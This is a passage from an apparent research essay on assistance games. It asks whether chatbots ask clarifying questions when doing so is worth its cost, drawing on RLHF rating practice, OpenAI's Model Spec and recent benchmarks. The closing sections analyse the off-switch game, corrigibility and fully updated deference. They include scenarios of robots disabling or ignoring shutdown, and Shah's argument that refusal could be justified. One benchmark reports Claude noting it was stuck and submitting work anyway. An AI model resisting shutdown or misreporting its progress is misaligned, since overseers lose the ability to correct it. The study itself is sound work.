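where π₀ is the fine-tuned network, r is the score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They used β = 0.02. Suppose the fine-tuned network asks a question 10% of the time and otherwise tidies the formatting, and 60% of raters prefer the question. A reward model that fits this preference scores the question about 0.41 higher, which multiplies the odds of asking by about 600 million. The chatbot would then practically always ask. If only 40% of raters preferred the question, it would practically never ask.

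Real training stops well short of this ideal, and reward models make mistakes. Still, the formula shows how a small change in raters' instructions could make a chatbot gain or lose a habit.

It also matters who does the rating, because OpenAI's contractors judged replies to other people's prompts and couldn't see what the replies were for. The reward covered only a single turn, so a contractor rating a clarifying question had to imagine how the user would have answered it. Contractors agreed about 73% of the time, but to save money, usually only one of them labelled each comparison, so the data seldom recorded that two people had read the same request differently.

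In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to an assistance game by having people choose between two replies to their own requests. These raters knew what they wanted, so they could tell a useful question from one that missed the point. But they were still choosing only the next reply, before seeing where a question would lead.

Ratings can teach a network to take account of its own uncertainty. OpenAssistant told volunteers to rank a reply that admits ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Suppose a reward model learns to score an admission of ignorance at 0.6, a correct answer at 1 and a wrong answer at 0. A chatbot then scores higher on average by admitting ignorance whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. To do this well, it needs some internal estimate of that chance, although no developer has defined one. Ratings could teach a chatbot when to ask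 clarifying questions in the same way, if raters knew what the user meant. "No explicit belief over θ" describes the training method, but doesn't settle what the trained network has learned to represent.

The best documented case of an instruction turning into a habit is hedging about facts. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed several factors, and included the pumpkin being obliterated among the likelier outcomes. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", which may have led the contractors to favour replies that hedged and the reward model to learn that preference.

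They did not test this by changing the instruction and training again, but the mistake fits their explanation. An assistant that hedged only when it was uncertain should have been fairly confident about the pumpkin, unless it didn't know the answer. That is possible, because GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built from, replied that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. Askell and colleagues had warned about a similar problem with imitation, in which a model copies the manner of a humble expert without being honest about what it knows.

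The evidence is weaker still for clarifying questions. Kilcher and colleagues observed that models trained on their data followed the guidelines closely, but did not report how often those models asked about unclear requests. OpenAI's researchers wrote that the exact effect of different instructions on model behaviour needed more study.

### OpenAI's rules since 2024

In 2024, OpenAI began publishing its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes one of the first version's default behaviours as "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". Another default was to support the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use, where software reads the model's output. By February 2025, the rule on clarifying questions had changed slightly. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, lists it as stating assumptions and asking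 clarifying questions when appropriate. It was a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule, which users and developers can override implicitly.

For ordinary chat, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* leans towards guessing. When a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions when appropriate. For example, someone who pastes in an error message without comment probably wants an explanation. The assistant should generally presume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want. It should also avoid trivial questions, though OpenAI doesn't specify how many questions it should ask.

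Stricter rules apply when the assistant works on its own. OpenAI added most of them in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent. The user and the assistant must share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop and check. The assistant should resolve the most important uncertainties about what the user wants while interrupting as little as possible, at the start and later.

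OpenAI illustrates this with a user who wants a business trip to London booked through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant sends one message that proposes three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, says it will assume non-stop flights, and asks whether this is right. The user can correct any of these at once, which takes less effort than answering a series of questions.

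In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. Although the request is fairly clear, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, so that the user can get them back. But when a user who has switched on automatic code changes asks the assistant to fix a memory leak, it does so without asking, because the user has already allowed it to edit the code.

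When the assistant's user is a developer's program, the program may expect output in a precise format, and a clarifying question could break it. OpenAI notes that the assistant cannot know whether such an application has a separate end user, and in an assistance game, a question has no value if nobody is there to answer it.

OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer guidance on false premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It lists no change to the rules on clarifying questions, though it also mentions small, unspecified edits.

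Product design can also reduce the need for questions. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan at the start of a response so that the user can redirect it while it works. The company advertised the model as needing "less back and forth". Suppose seeing the plan lets the user fix a wrong reading of "clean this up" at a loss of 0.05 instead of 0.2. A question is then worth asking only if it subtracts less than 0.015, down from 0.06, so a model that asked as often as before would ask too many questions.

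The same notes show OpenAI adjusting its chatbots' conversational style. An update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. Another update 13 days later cut down on teaser phrases such as "If you want…". How often a chatbot hedges or offers more help can therefore change within weeks because of a product decision, even if the model's uncertainty about its users stays the same.

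### The same calculation in words

Some of these rules closely resemble an assistance game written in English. The *Model Spec* gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files, a risk that OpenAI (2025) had described in the February version. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants. For autonomous work, it should err on the side of "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". Much of an assistance game's calculation of when to ask has a counterpart in the October version.

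| In the assistance game | In OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|
| Prior belief about θ | Presume ordinary, reasonable goals |
| Value of information | Work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user |
| Penalty for asking | Avoid trivial questions and needless interruptions |
| Loss from a wrong guess | Limit irreversible harm from misunderstandings |
| Acting while still uncertain | Prefer steps that are easy to reverse |

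OpenAI warns that if the assistant asks for confirmation of trivial actions too often, users may get into the habit of approving everything, an effect the simple arithmetic leaves out. If a user will say yes whatever they want, "yes" is equally likely under every θ, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the assistant's belief. Needless questions can therefore make later answers less informative. An assistance game could include this effect, but only if its user model allowed for users who stop paying attention.

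The rules and the game can also lead to different actions. If the assistant is still uncertain after trying to clarify the user's preferences, OpenAI wants the assistant's assumptions to be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. Suppose deleting duplicate rows is worth 1 to the 70% of users who wanted that and −2 to the other 30%, while leaving the file alone is worth 0. If the assistant can't ask, deleting has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a player in the game deletes the rows. OpenAI's rule is more cautious than maximising the average, and it favours leaving the rows alone because deletion is unacceptable on a plausible reading of the request. Both would lead to the same choice if the game's reward function penalised destroying data more heavily.

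A larger difference is that OpenAI's staff have, in effect, done part of the weighing in advance for users in general. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant could in theory work out some default behaviours from higher-level principles, but it writes the defaults down because doing this "on the fly" is impractical and makes behaviour less predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, and that specific policies compress many judgement calls into guidance.

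The division isn't complete, because a chatbot still has to decide whether an action is irreversible or a request ambiguous. Many current models also reason in words before they reply. A model might write that deletion can't be undone and that the user may only have wanted the files sorted, and then decide to ask. This would be a rough version of the calculation, done during the conversation for one user. Even if the model learned to reason this way from written rules, its reasoning would still give some support to the claim that chatbots behave as if they were playing an assistance game.

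### Descent or common sense

Even if the rules express the logic of an assistance game, the documents give little sign that they were based on the theory. Neither the InstructGPT paper nor the OpenAssistant paper cites any work on CIRL. The InstructGPT paper does cite Leike and colleagues' 2018 research plan, which discusses CIRL, for its aim of training models to act on the user's intention. Leike and Paul Christiano also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so people on the project knew the theory, but the instructions to contractors show no trace of it.

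These instructions refer to ordinary work instead. OpenAI advised InstructGPT's contractors to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The *Model Spec* compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, and agreeing on the limits of a task to a consulting firm submitting a scope of work. It also refers to the principle of least privilege, a software security rule that a program should have only the access it needs, when it discusses keeping the assistant's permissions narrow. Behaviour guidelines rarely cite research, so the absence of CIRL doesn't prove much. But consultants and employees have long had to decide whether to bother the client with a question, and someone who has done such work could have written these rules without knowing about CIRL.

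People also ask clarifying questions in everyday conversation. Kilcher and colleagues cite a 1991 chapter by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan on "grounding", which is how people in a conversation make sure they have understood each other. They cite it for a general remark about studying human interaction, not as the source of their rule about unclear requests. Still, the chapter shows that researchers were studying the behaviour 25 years before CIRL.

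Older dialogue systems also checked what users wanted. Telephone booking systems routinely read a caller's request back before acting on it. In the 2000s, some researchers built spoken dialogue systems as POMDPs, with the caller's goal as the hidden state and a penalty for every extra question. Even a developer who wanted to calculate exactly when to ask could have found a method without reading about assistance games.

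So a shared problem, that of acting on vague instructions, explains the resemblance better than descent does.

One weakness in the case for guidelines is that some written rules may describe behaviour that training had already produced. OpenAI says that much of the *Model Spec* summarises existing work on model behaviour, and that the text usually aims to be zero to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour.

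OpenAI once advised its models to show their work before answering difficult problems that involve calculation, but it says newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. Models might also learn to ask clarifying questions without a written rule, if a developer scored them on whether a long task turned out as the user wanted and a simulated user could answer their questions. That would be much closer to training in an assistance game. OpenAI doesn't say that its models learned to ask questions this way, but the possibility makes written rules a less certain explanation for the chatbots of 2026 than for those of 2022.

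## Whether assistants ask when a question is worth its cost

Written rules and an assistance game can both lead a chatbot to ask clarifying questions, but they differ in how the number of questions should change with the circumstances.

### The test

Suppose the likelier reading of a request has probability p, a wrong guess ends up worth L less than a right one, and asking subtracts k for the user's time and annoyance. If the user answers reliably, a player in an assistance game asks whenever

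(1 − p) · L > k.

The left side is the value of information. In the spreadsheet example, L was 2 when the user couldn't correct a mistake and 0.2 when the user could. Questions should therefore become more common as uncertainty or L rises, and rarer as k rises.

Some researchers have built assistants that apply a version of this rule directly. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected gain from an answer against the user's effort in giving it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also counts the corrections a user might make after the assistant has acted. The test here is whether ordinary assistants that were not programmed with the rule behave as if they followed it.

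To pass, an assistant would need to do more than habitually question vague requests. Because the rule multiplies uncertainty by loss, uncertainty should matter more when mistakes are serious. Raising the chance of a wrong guess from 10% to 30% adds 0.4 to the value of asking when the loss, L, is 2, but only 0.04 when L is 0.2. A question is also worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does.

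People come fairly close to asking only when a question is worth asking. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 participants choose replies in scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, name one kind of drink, or ask what the customer feels like. In the researchers' model, the value of asking is the smaller of the chance of naming the wrong kind of drink and the penalty for reciting the whole list. With the average values they fitted to the data, the model gives a 62% chance of asking when the list is long and the customer's taste is unknown, falling to 49% when the taste is almost certain and to 44% when the list is short.

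In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask or act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The rating for asking was about 20 points out of 100 higher when the instruction was ambiguous than when it was clear, but more ambiguity didn't raise it further. It rose by another 4 or 5 points when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door. An assistance game is compatible with the lack of a further rise from extra ambiguity, because a random guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, and if asking is easy, it is worthwhile in both cases.

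A chatbot could learn this sensitivity by imitating people, so passing the test would be only weak evidence for the theory. Failing it would be more informative, because a chatbot that asks at the wrong times isn't playing the assistance game well, whatever its developer intended.

### What a rater of single replies sees

There is reason to expect assistants to sometimes guess when they should ask. In the spreadsheet example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the user wants tidier formatting, no chance to correct a mistake, and a penalty of 0.1 for asking. Guessing is then worth 0.4 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9. But if a rater compares a tidied spreadsheet with a reply that only asks a question, the rater's choice depends on whether they know what the user wanted and whether they imagine the conversation continuing.

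| Rater | Value of the finished spreadsheet | Value of the question | Share preferring the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the user's wish, judges the reply alone | 1 or −1 | −0.1 | 70% |
| Knows the user's wish, imagines the next turn | 1 or −1 | 0.9 | 70% |
| Doesn't know the wish, judges the reply alone | 0.4 on average | −0.1 | 100% |
| Doesn't know the wish, imagines the next turn | 0.4 on average | 0.9 | 0% |

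A rater who judges only the reply sees the inconvenience of a question but not the better spreadsheet it would have led to. This common criticism of single-turn rewards is correct, but having raters imagine the next turn doesn't always fix the problem. The 70% of raters who wanted tidier formatting prefer a reply that guesses correctly to a question that would have produced the same result slightly later. For them the guess is only 0.1 better than asking, while for the other 30% it is 1.9 worse. Most ratings therefore favor the guess, as with the duplicate rows earlier, even though asking is worth 0.5 more on average.

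A reward for the whole conversation corrects this if it measures how good each outcome was. If people only picked the better of two whole conversations, 70% would still pick the lucky guess.

In this example, raters favour the question only if they don't know what the user wants and they think ahead. InstructGPT's contractors often didn't know what the user wanted, because they were rating replies to other people's prompts. Single-turn ratings therefore discourage questions, but instructing raters to think ahead could offset some of this effect.

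Coding agents face a related incentive because developers also train them on whether their programs pass tests. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue that neither this training nor RLHF penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Standard coding benchmarks supply complete instructions, so agents have little reason to ask questions. A lucky guess about a missing requirement also scores as well as an answer the agent has checked.

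### Whether assistants ask about what matters

The most demanding prediction is that an assistant should ask about facts that could change its plan. In November 2026, Tang, Fan and colleagues tested this with 43 planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions*. In one task, an AI agent schedules door-to-door rides for two vehicles, and a simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records. One is that Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Another is that Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan.

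The researchers did not have to judge by eye which facts mattered. For each one, a solver computed

Δ = min over plans x of max{loss of x if the fact is absent, loss of x if it holds},

where a loss of 0 means the best possible plan and 1 means a plan that can't work. If a single plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero. A fact can be bad news and still have a Δ of zero. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so knowing the price wouldn't have helped.

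Before submitting a first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the irrelevant facts that resembled them. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing. On the larger tasks, the slight preference for relevant facts disappeared. In the main group of large problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

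The operator could send up to 15 messages, and the agents knew that their first plan would count. But GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, began with an unworkable plan on 58% of tasks. Its average loss was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it had all the facts from the start, so its main difficulty was finding out the facts.

The comparison with lookalikes is a little harsh on the models. Before asking, an agent doesn't know whether vehicle 2's deadline is a harmless 10:40 or, say, 8:00. The value of information depends on all the answers the operator might give, while Δ depends only on the true one, so even a perfect player would ask some questions that turned out not to matter. This may explain part of the small gap, but not why the models missed around half of the facts they needed.

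Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without supplying the missing fact, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. If each round of correction subtracts 0.2 and these replies teach the assistant nothing, a wrong guess takes about 1.75 rounds to fix and subtracts 0.35. In the spreadsheet example, guessing first would then yield slightly less than 0.9 instead of 0.94, so asking would be better. A developer who tests assistants on an over-helpful simulated user will therefore underestimate how useful questions are.

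Agents that operate phone apps also miss necessary questions and ask unnecessary ones. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that an agent could find in a user's history from those that only the user can supply. By default, agents asked about at most 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply, and between 60% and 77% of their questions were necessary. Adding a separate clarification phase led to more questions and more successful tasks, but a smaller share of the questions were necessary.

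In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested agents on tasks that gave them about as much reason to ask as possible. They took 300 programming and database tasks and introduced three to five flaws into each, which were gaps, ambiguities or contradictions. An agent could not pass without resolving all of them and could not realistically guess the answers, but it could ask a simulated person at any point. With complete information, the four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% and GPT-5.3-Codex 5%. Claude's questions covered 61% of the flaws in these tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's covered 14%. On the programming tasks, no model's questions covered more than 37%.

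An agent can fail to ask because it doesn't notice that it is missing information, or it can notice and carry on anyway. The GPT models mostly proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude often noticed. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. (A language model classified the failures.) Claude's behavior is hard to reconcile with an assistance game, in which a player who is stuck asks for help if someone is available and asking carries little or no penalty.

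### Whether questions follow uncertainty

To test whether a model asks more questions when it is more uncertain, researchers need a measure of what it believes. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out of 24 similar ones. They replayed recorded turns to three OpenAI models and separately asked each model how likely every piece was to be the intended one. The answers resemble the belief b in an assistance game. Their entropy, −Σ b ln b, is higher when the probability is spread over more pieces.

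When the models saw the pieces as images, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of turns, the newer GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. All three were less likely to place a piece as entropy rose, as the theory predicts. But entropy predicted mistakes poorly. In a random pair of one wrong and one right placement, the wrong one had the higher entropy only 55–66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

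The models also asked less often than their stated probabilities would justify. GPT-4.1 assigned an average probability of 55% to the pieces it placed, and it was right 53% of the time. If L is 2, an assistant that is 55% sure should ask unless the question subtracts more than 0.9. People were also unlikely to catch mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded turns to people who could see only the AI's usual message, and these people accepted 78% of wrong placements, about the same rate as for right ones. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut this to 57% and barely changed how often people accepted right placements. Stating an assumption therefore makes mistakes easier to notice, even when the assistant doesn't ask a question.

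Another part of the study comes close to showing whether the models calculate when to hold back or do so out of habit. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, errors and entropy rose, and the models more often placed nothing. The researchers then left the instructions alone and added lookalike pieces to the board. Errors rose again, from 19% to 50%, but entropy hardly moved and the models were almost no more likely to hold back. The models responded much more to vague wording than to ambiguity in the situation, as one would expect if they had learned from examples that vague requests call for caution.

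Mistaken beliefs could also explain this result. When the board had lookalikes, the models tended to shift their confidence to a wrong piece instead of spreading it over several. A player in an assistance game who held the same mistaken belief would not ask either.

In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (January 2026), Ali, Sieker and colleagues found both patterns in one simple game. A model sees three grids of coloured squares and must work out which one a person described. The researchers told the models to ask when uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked on 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the others. It also asked about items it found hard. In an earlier round without questions, it had answered 71% of the items it later asked about correctly, compared with 91% overall.

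Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from Alibaba, asked questions on about 24% of both easy and hard items, which looks much more like a habit. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task, and its accuracy on the items where it asked fell from 78% to 74% after it received answers. Both models were told to ask when unsure, so a general instruction like this is not enough to produce the behaviour the theory calls for. Some systems do better. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a group of cooperating coding agents that asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

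People and models may also be unsure about different things. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied conversations in which one person tells another what to build in Minecraft. The builders almost never asked about ambiguous phrases such as "the previous one". Instead, they placed some blocks and checked with "like that?". Their other questions were about the task, such as whether to repeat a pattern on the other side. Language models given the same conversations asked more about ambiguous phrases and less about the task.

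The builders' approach makes sense when blocks are easy to move, because L is then small. Even so, one builder had to redo a lot of work. The models' questions seem to depend more on the wording. They also differ from what people did in the same conversations, which makes it less likely that the models simply copied ordinary human dialogue.

### Whether questions become rarer when they are a burden

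Few experiments vary the burden of asking. The most direct is in *LHAW* by Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), who, like Trinh's team, work at Scale AI. They made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks. They told the agents that critical information might be missing and that a simulated user could supply it. Some agents asked questions in far more runs than others.

| Model | Using software tools | Office work | Repairing code |
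|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

On the code-repair tasks, every model was missing the same facts, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in most runs and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Differences this large probably come from how each company trained its model, though better guessing about the missing facts can explain some of them. Without a user to ask, Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of these tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 69%. With a user available, GPT-5.2 solved 91% and Sonnet 4.5 still solved 79%.

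To vary how much a question would burden the user, Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the tool-use tasks 300 times with each of several notes about the user. It asked 266 questions when the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, 241 when the user was busy with other work but available, and 124 when the user was an executive who should not be disturbed. Asking questions raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. The 142 extra questions to the supervisor therefore added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, compared with 0.13 for each question to the executive, as one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 dropped its least useful questions first. It also asked more often when the missing information was essential than when it could infer it.

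This experiment matches the theory best of the group, but its notes gave the model instructions as well as describing the user. The supervisor's note ended with "Do not guess", and the executive's told Sonnet 4.5 to make reasonable assumptions about minor details and interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The researchers had therefore partly decided for the model when a question was worth asking, and a model that was just good at following instructions would produce the same numbers.

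A cleaner test would state only how long the user takes to reply, or whether the user can undo a mistake, and let the assistant work out whether to ask. None of these experiments varied how easily a mistake could be undone while keeping the request the same, so one of the theory's clearest predictions about chatbots is still largely untested.

### Questions in everyday use

Experiments usually remove information on purpose, which makes questions more valuable than they normally are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty.

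That is plausible, but complex tasks differ from simple ones in several ways. They leave more room for misunderstanding, take longer, and have more steps where something could go wrong. People may also be more likely to use Plan Mode for them, and Anthropic says this feature may affect the agent's behaviour. The company also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, but its data do not show how often.

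Many of these pauses had little to do with what the user wanted. Claude, which classified its own stops, attributed 35% to offering a choice between approaches, 13% to clarifying a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to seeking approval. Another 21% were to collect test results or diagnostic information, and 12% were to request passwords or other access, which an agent would have to ask for even if it knew the user's goal perfectly.

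Anthropic also states that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so training is a documented cause of Claude's habit. Anthropic doesn't explain in the study whether it uses example conversations or rewards for how whole sessions turn out.

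## Whether deference in assistants rests on uncertainty about what people want

An assistant that lets people stop it, correct it or shut it down hands them a much larger decision than one that asks a clarifying question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a small assistance game to show that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch working. The developers of Claude and ChatGPT also want their models to accept correction, but they mostly give a different reason, which still applies when a model is confident that it knows best and uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer.

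### The off-switch game

A robot has thought of an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't, and U may be negative. The robot has three options:

- act immediately, bypassing the person, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

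A rational person blocks the action whenever U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). For every possible U, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0. The same must then be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately gives 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person blocks the action when U is negative. If waiting has a drawback, such as a delay, it is still the best option as long as the drawback reduces that average by less than 4.

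A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to leave its off switch working, because whether the person uses it is evidence of what they want, like the answer to a clarifying question. A robot that is certain of its goal has no such reason, and unless the person is perfectly rational, it does better by disabling the switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so this holds even if nobody gave the robot a wish to survive.

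The result also requires the robot to treat the switch as evidence about U. If it believed the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would yield only half of 2, and the robot would do better to act.

Real people are neither perfectly rational nor random. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever U is. In the example, waiting then yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε,

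which drops to 2, the value of acting, when ε reaches 0.4. That is also the robot's probability that the action is bad. More generally, if the robot gives probability p to the action being good, and p is at least one half, waiting is better only while ε < 1 − p. The robot should defer for as long as the person is less likely to be wrong about the action than the robot is. If the person errs 5% of the time, a robot that is 60% sure should wait, and a robot that is 99% sure should not.

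Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this implication. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which they think should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they proved that the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. The second is what the robot would lose on average if people overruled it at random. With a perfectly rational person and μ = 2, the gain is about 3.1 when the standard deviation σ is 10, but about 0.009 when σ is 1. The incentive never disappears, but in a confident robot it is so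 small that a slight delay or a rare human mistake outweighs it.

These findings depend little on the normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on only five summary statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot becomes less useful if its designer makes it less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. In their simulations, the robot's average value peaked when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. A chatbot designed with this extra doubt would keep asking for approval to do things it already had good reason to do.

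### A machine that misunderstands its own goal

Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators "regard as a corrective intervention", despite the default incentives to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this standard definition from Soares and colleagues (2015), and compares a system without this property to an employee who uses legal technicalities to prevent a company from firing them.

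By this definition, a corrigible system cooperates even when it thinks its creators are making a mistake, whereas the off-switch robot cooperates because it expects the person to be right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this is a serious weakness, because the robot may not cooperate when its idea of its task contains an error.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. But in one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ, and its prior is correct, but its uncertainty no longer matters because it rates the risky action above the safe one for either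 value of θ.

Carey then let the person order a shutdown before the robot did any damage. The faulty robot ignored the order. It calculated that carrying on was better for the person under either value of θ, so its only explanation for the order was a random slip, to which it assigned a probability below 1%. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which subtracts 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 from the average result. The other cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person would be better off without the robot, whatever orders they gave.

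When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person could get 0.9 on average, with 1 when the robot worked and 0 when it didn't. But a faulty robot had an incentive to avoid the point at which people could stop it, if it could. Rewarding the robot for shutting down didn't solve the problem either. If the reward was large, the robot shut itself down even when it was working properly. If the reward equalled what it expected from carrying on, a tiny drawback to avoiding the switch made it accept shutdown, and a tiny benefit made it avoid the switch.

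A careful programmer might catch a sign error, but Carey's point is more general, since an error in the prior would do the same damage. People want an off switch for cases where the rest of the design has failed, but the theorems about deference cover cases where the robot's prior and reward formula are correct.

An error in the user model can also block correction, as when the robot in the block-building game finished the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat this as a form of incorrigibility and give a general condition for it. Suppose k moves are equally sensible for the true goal, and all of them are among the m moves that are equally sensible for a wrong goal. Seeing one of these k moves then raises the robot's belief b in the true goal to at most b/(b + (1 − b)k/m), which is below 1 unless b was already 1. The robot still learns from the person, but not enough from that move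 to be certain of the true goal.

### After the machine has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it is uncertain will try to reduce its uncertainty by watching people. Eventually it will have learned everything it can from them. Its remaining doubts will then no longer affect what it does, and a person reaching for the off switch will give it no new information.

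That is harmless if the machine has learned what people want. But if its prior ruled out their true preferences, more evidence won't help. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is certain about the paperclips but not the colour, so it has a reason to listen to people only about colours.

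A robot that could foresee all this might resist shutdown long before it had finished learning. Suppose U is again +10 or −10, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the person errs 10% of the time. Waiting for the person's decision yields 5. If the robot could disable the switch, study the person until it knew U, and then choose, it would get 6, minus whatever the study used up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information. They wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

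Rohin Shah accepts that such a machine would sometimes refuse to be switched off, and thinks it would be right to refuse if its designers had correctly specified the possible rewards and how human behaviour reveals them. Similarly, caring parents don't grant a toddler's angry wish that they were dead. Shah also expects a well-designed machine to keep learning for a very long time before settling on an answer. If it had a billion years ahead of it, a thousand years would be a millionth of that time. Using them to learn a single fact would be worthwhile if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the fact would double the value of everything afterwards.

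Shah concedes that nobody knows how to get the specification exactly right, and that the safety margin may be narrow. A slightly wrong user model might lead to a slightly wrong reward function, which could still be catastrophic if the machine can't be turned off. But Shah doubts that small errors would easily produce a machine willing to murder people, since there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered. One critic replies that people's everyday actions reveal little about which distant futures they would prefer. Shah answers that a realistic machine would also learn from what people say.

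The two sides mostly agree on how such a machine would behave. They disagree on how likely its designers are to make a mistake that its learning can't fix, and the mathematics doesn't settle that. Chatbots today are nowhere near having learned all they could about their users, but a machine can stop deferring before it reaches that point. In the off-switch game, it will do so if it is 99% sure about a single action and the person errs 5% of the time.

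### When the person knows less than the assistant

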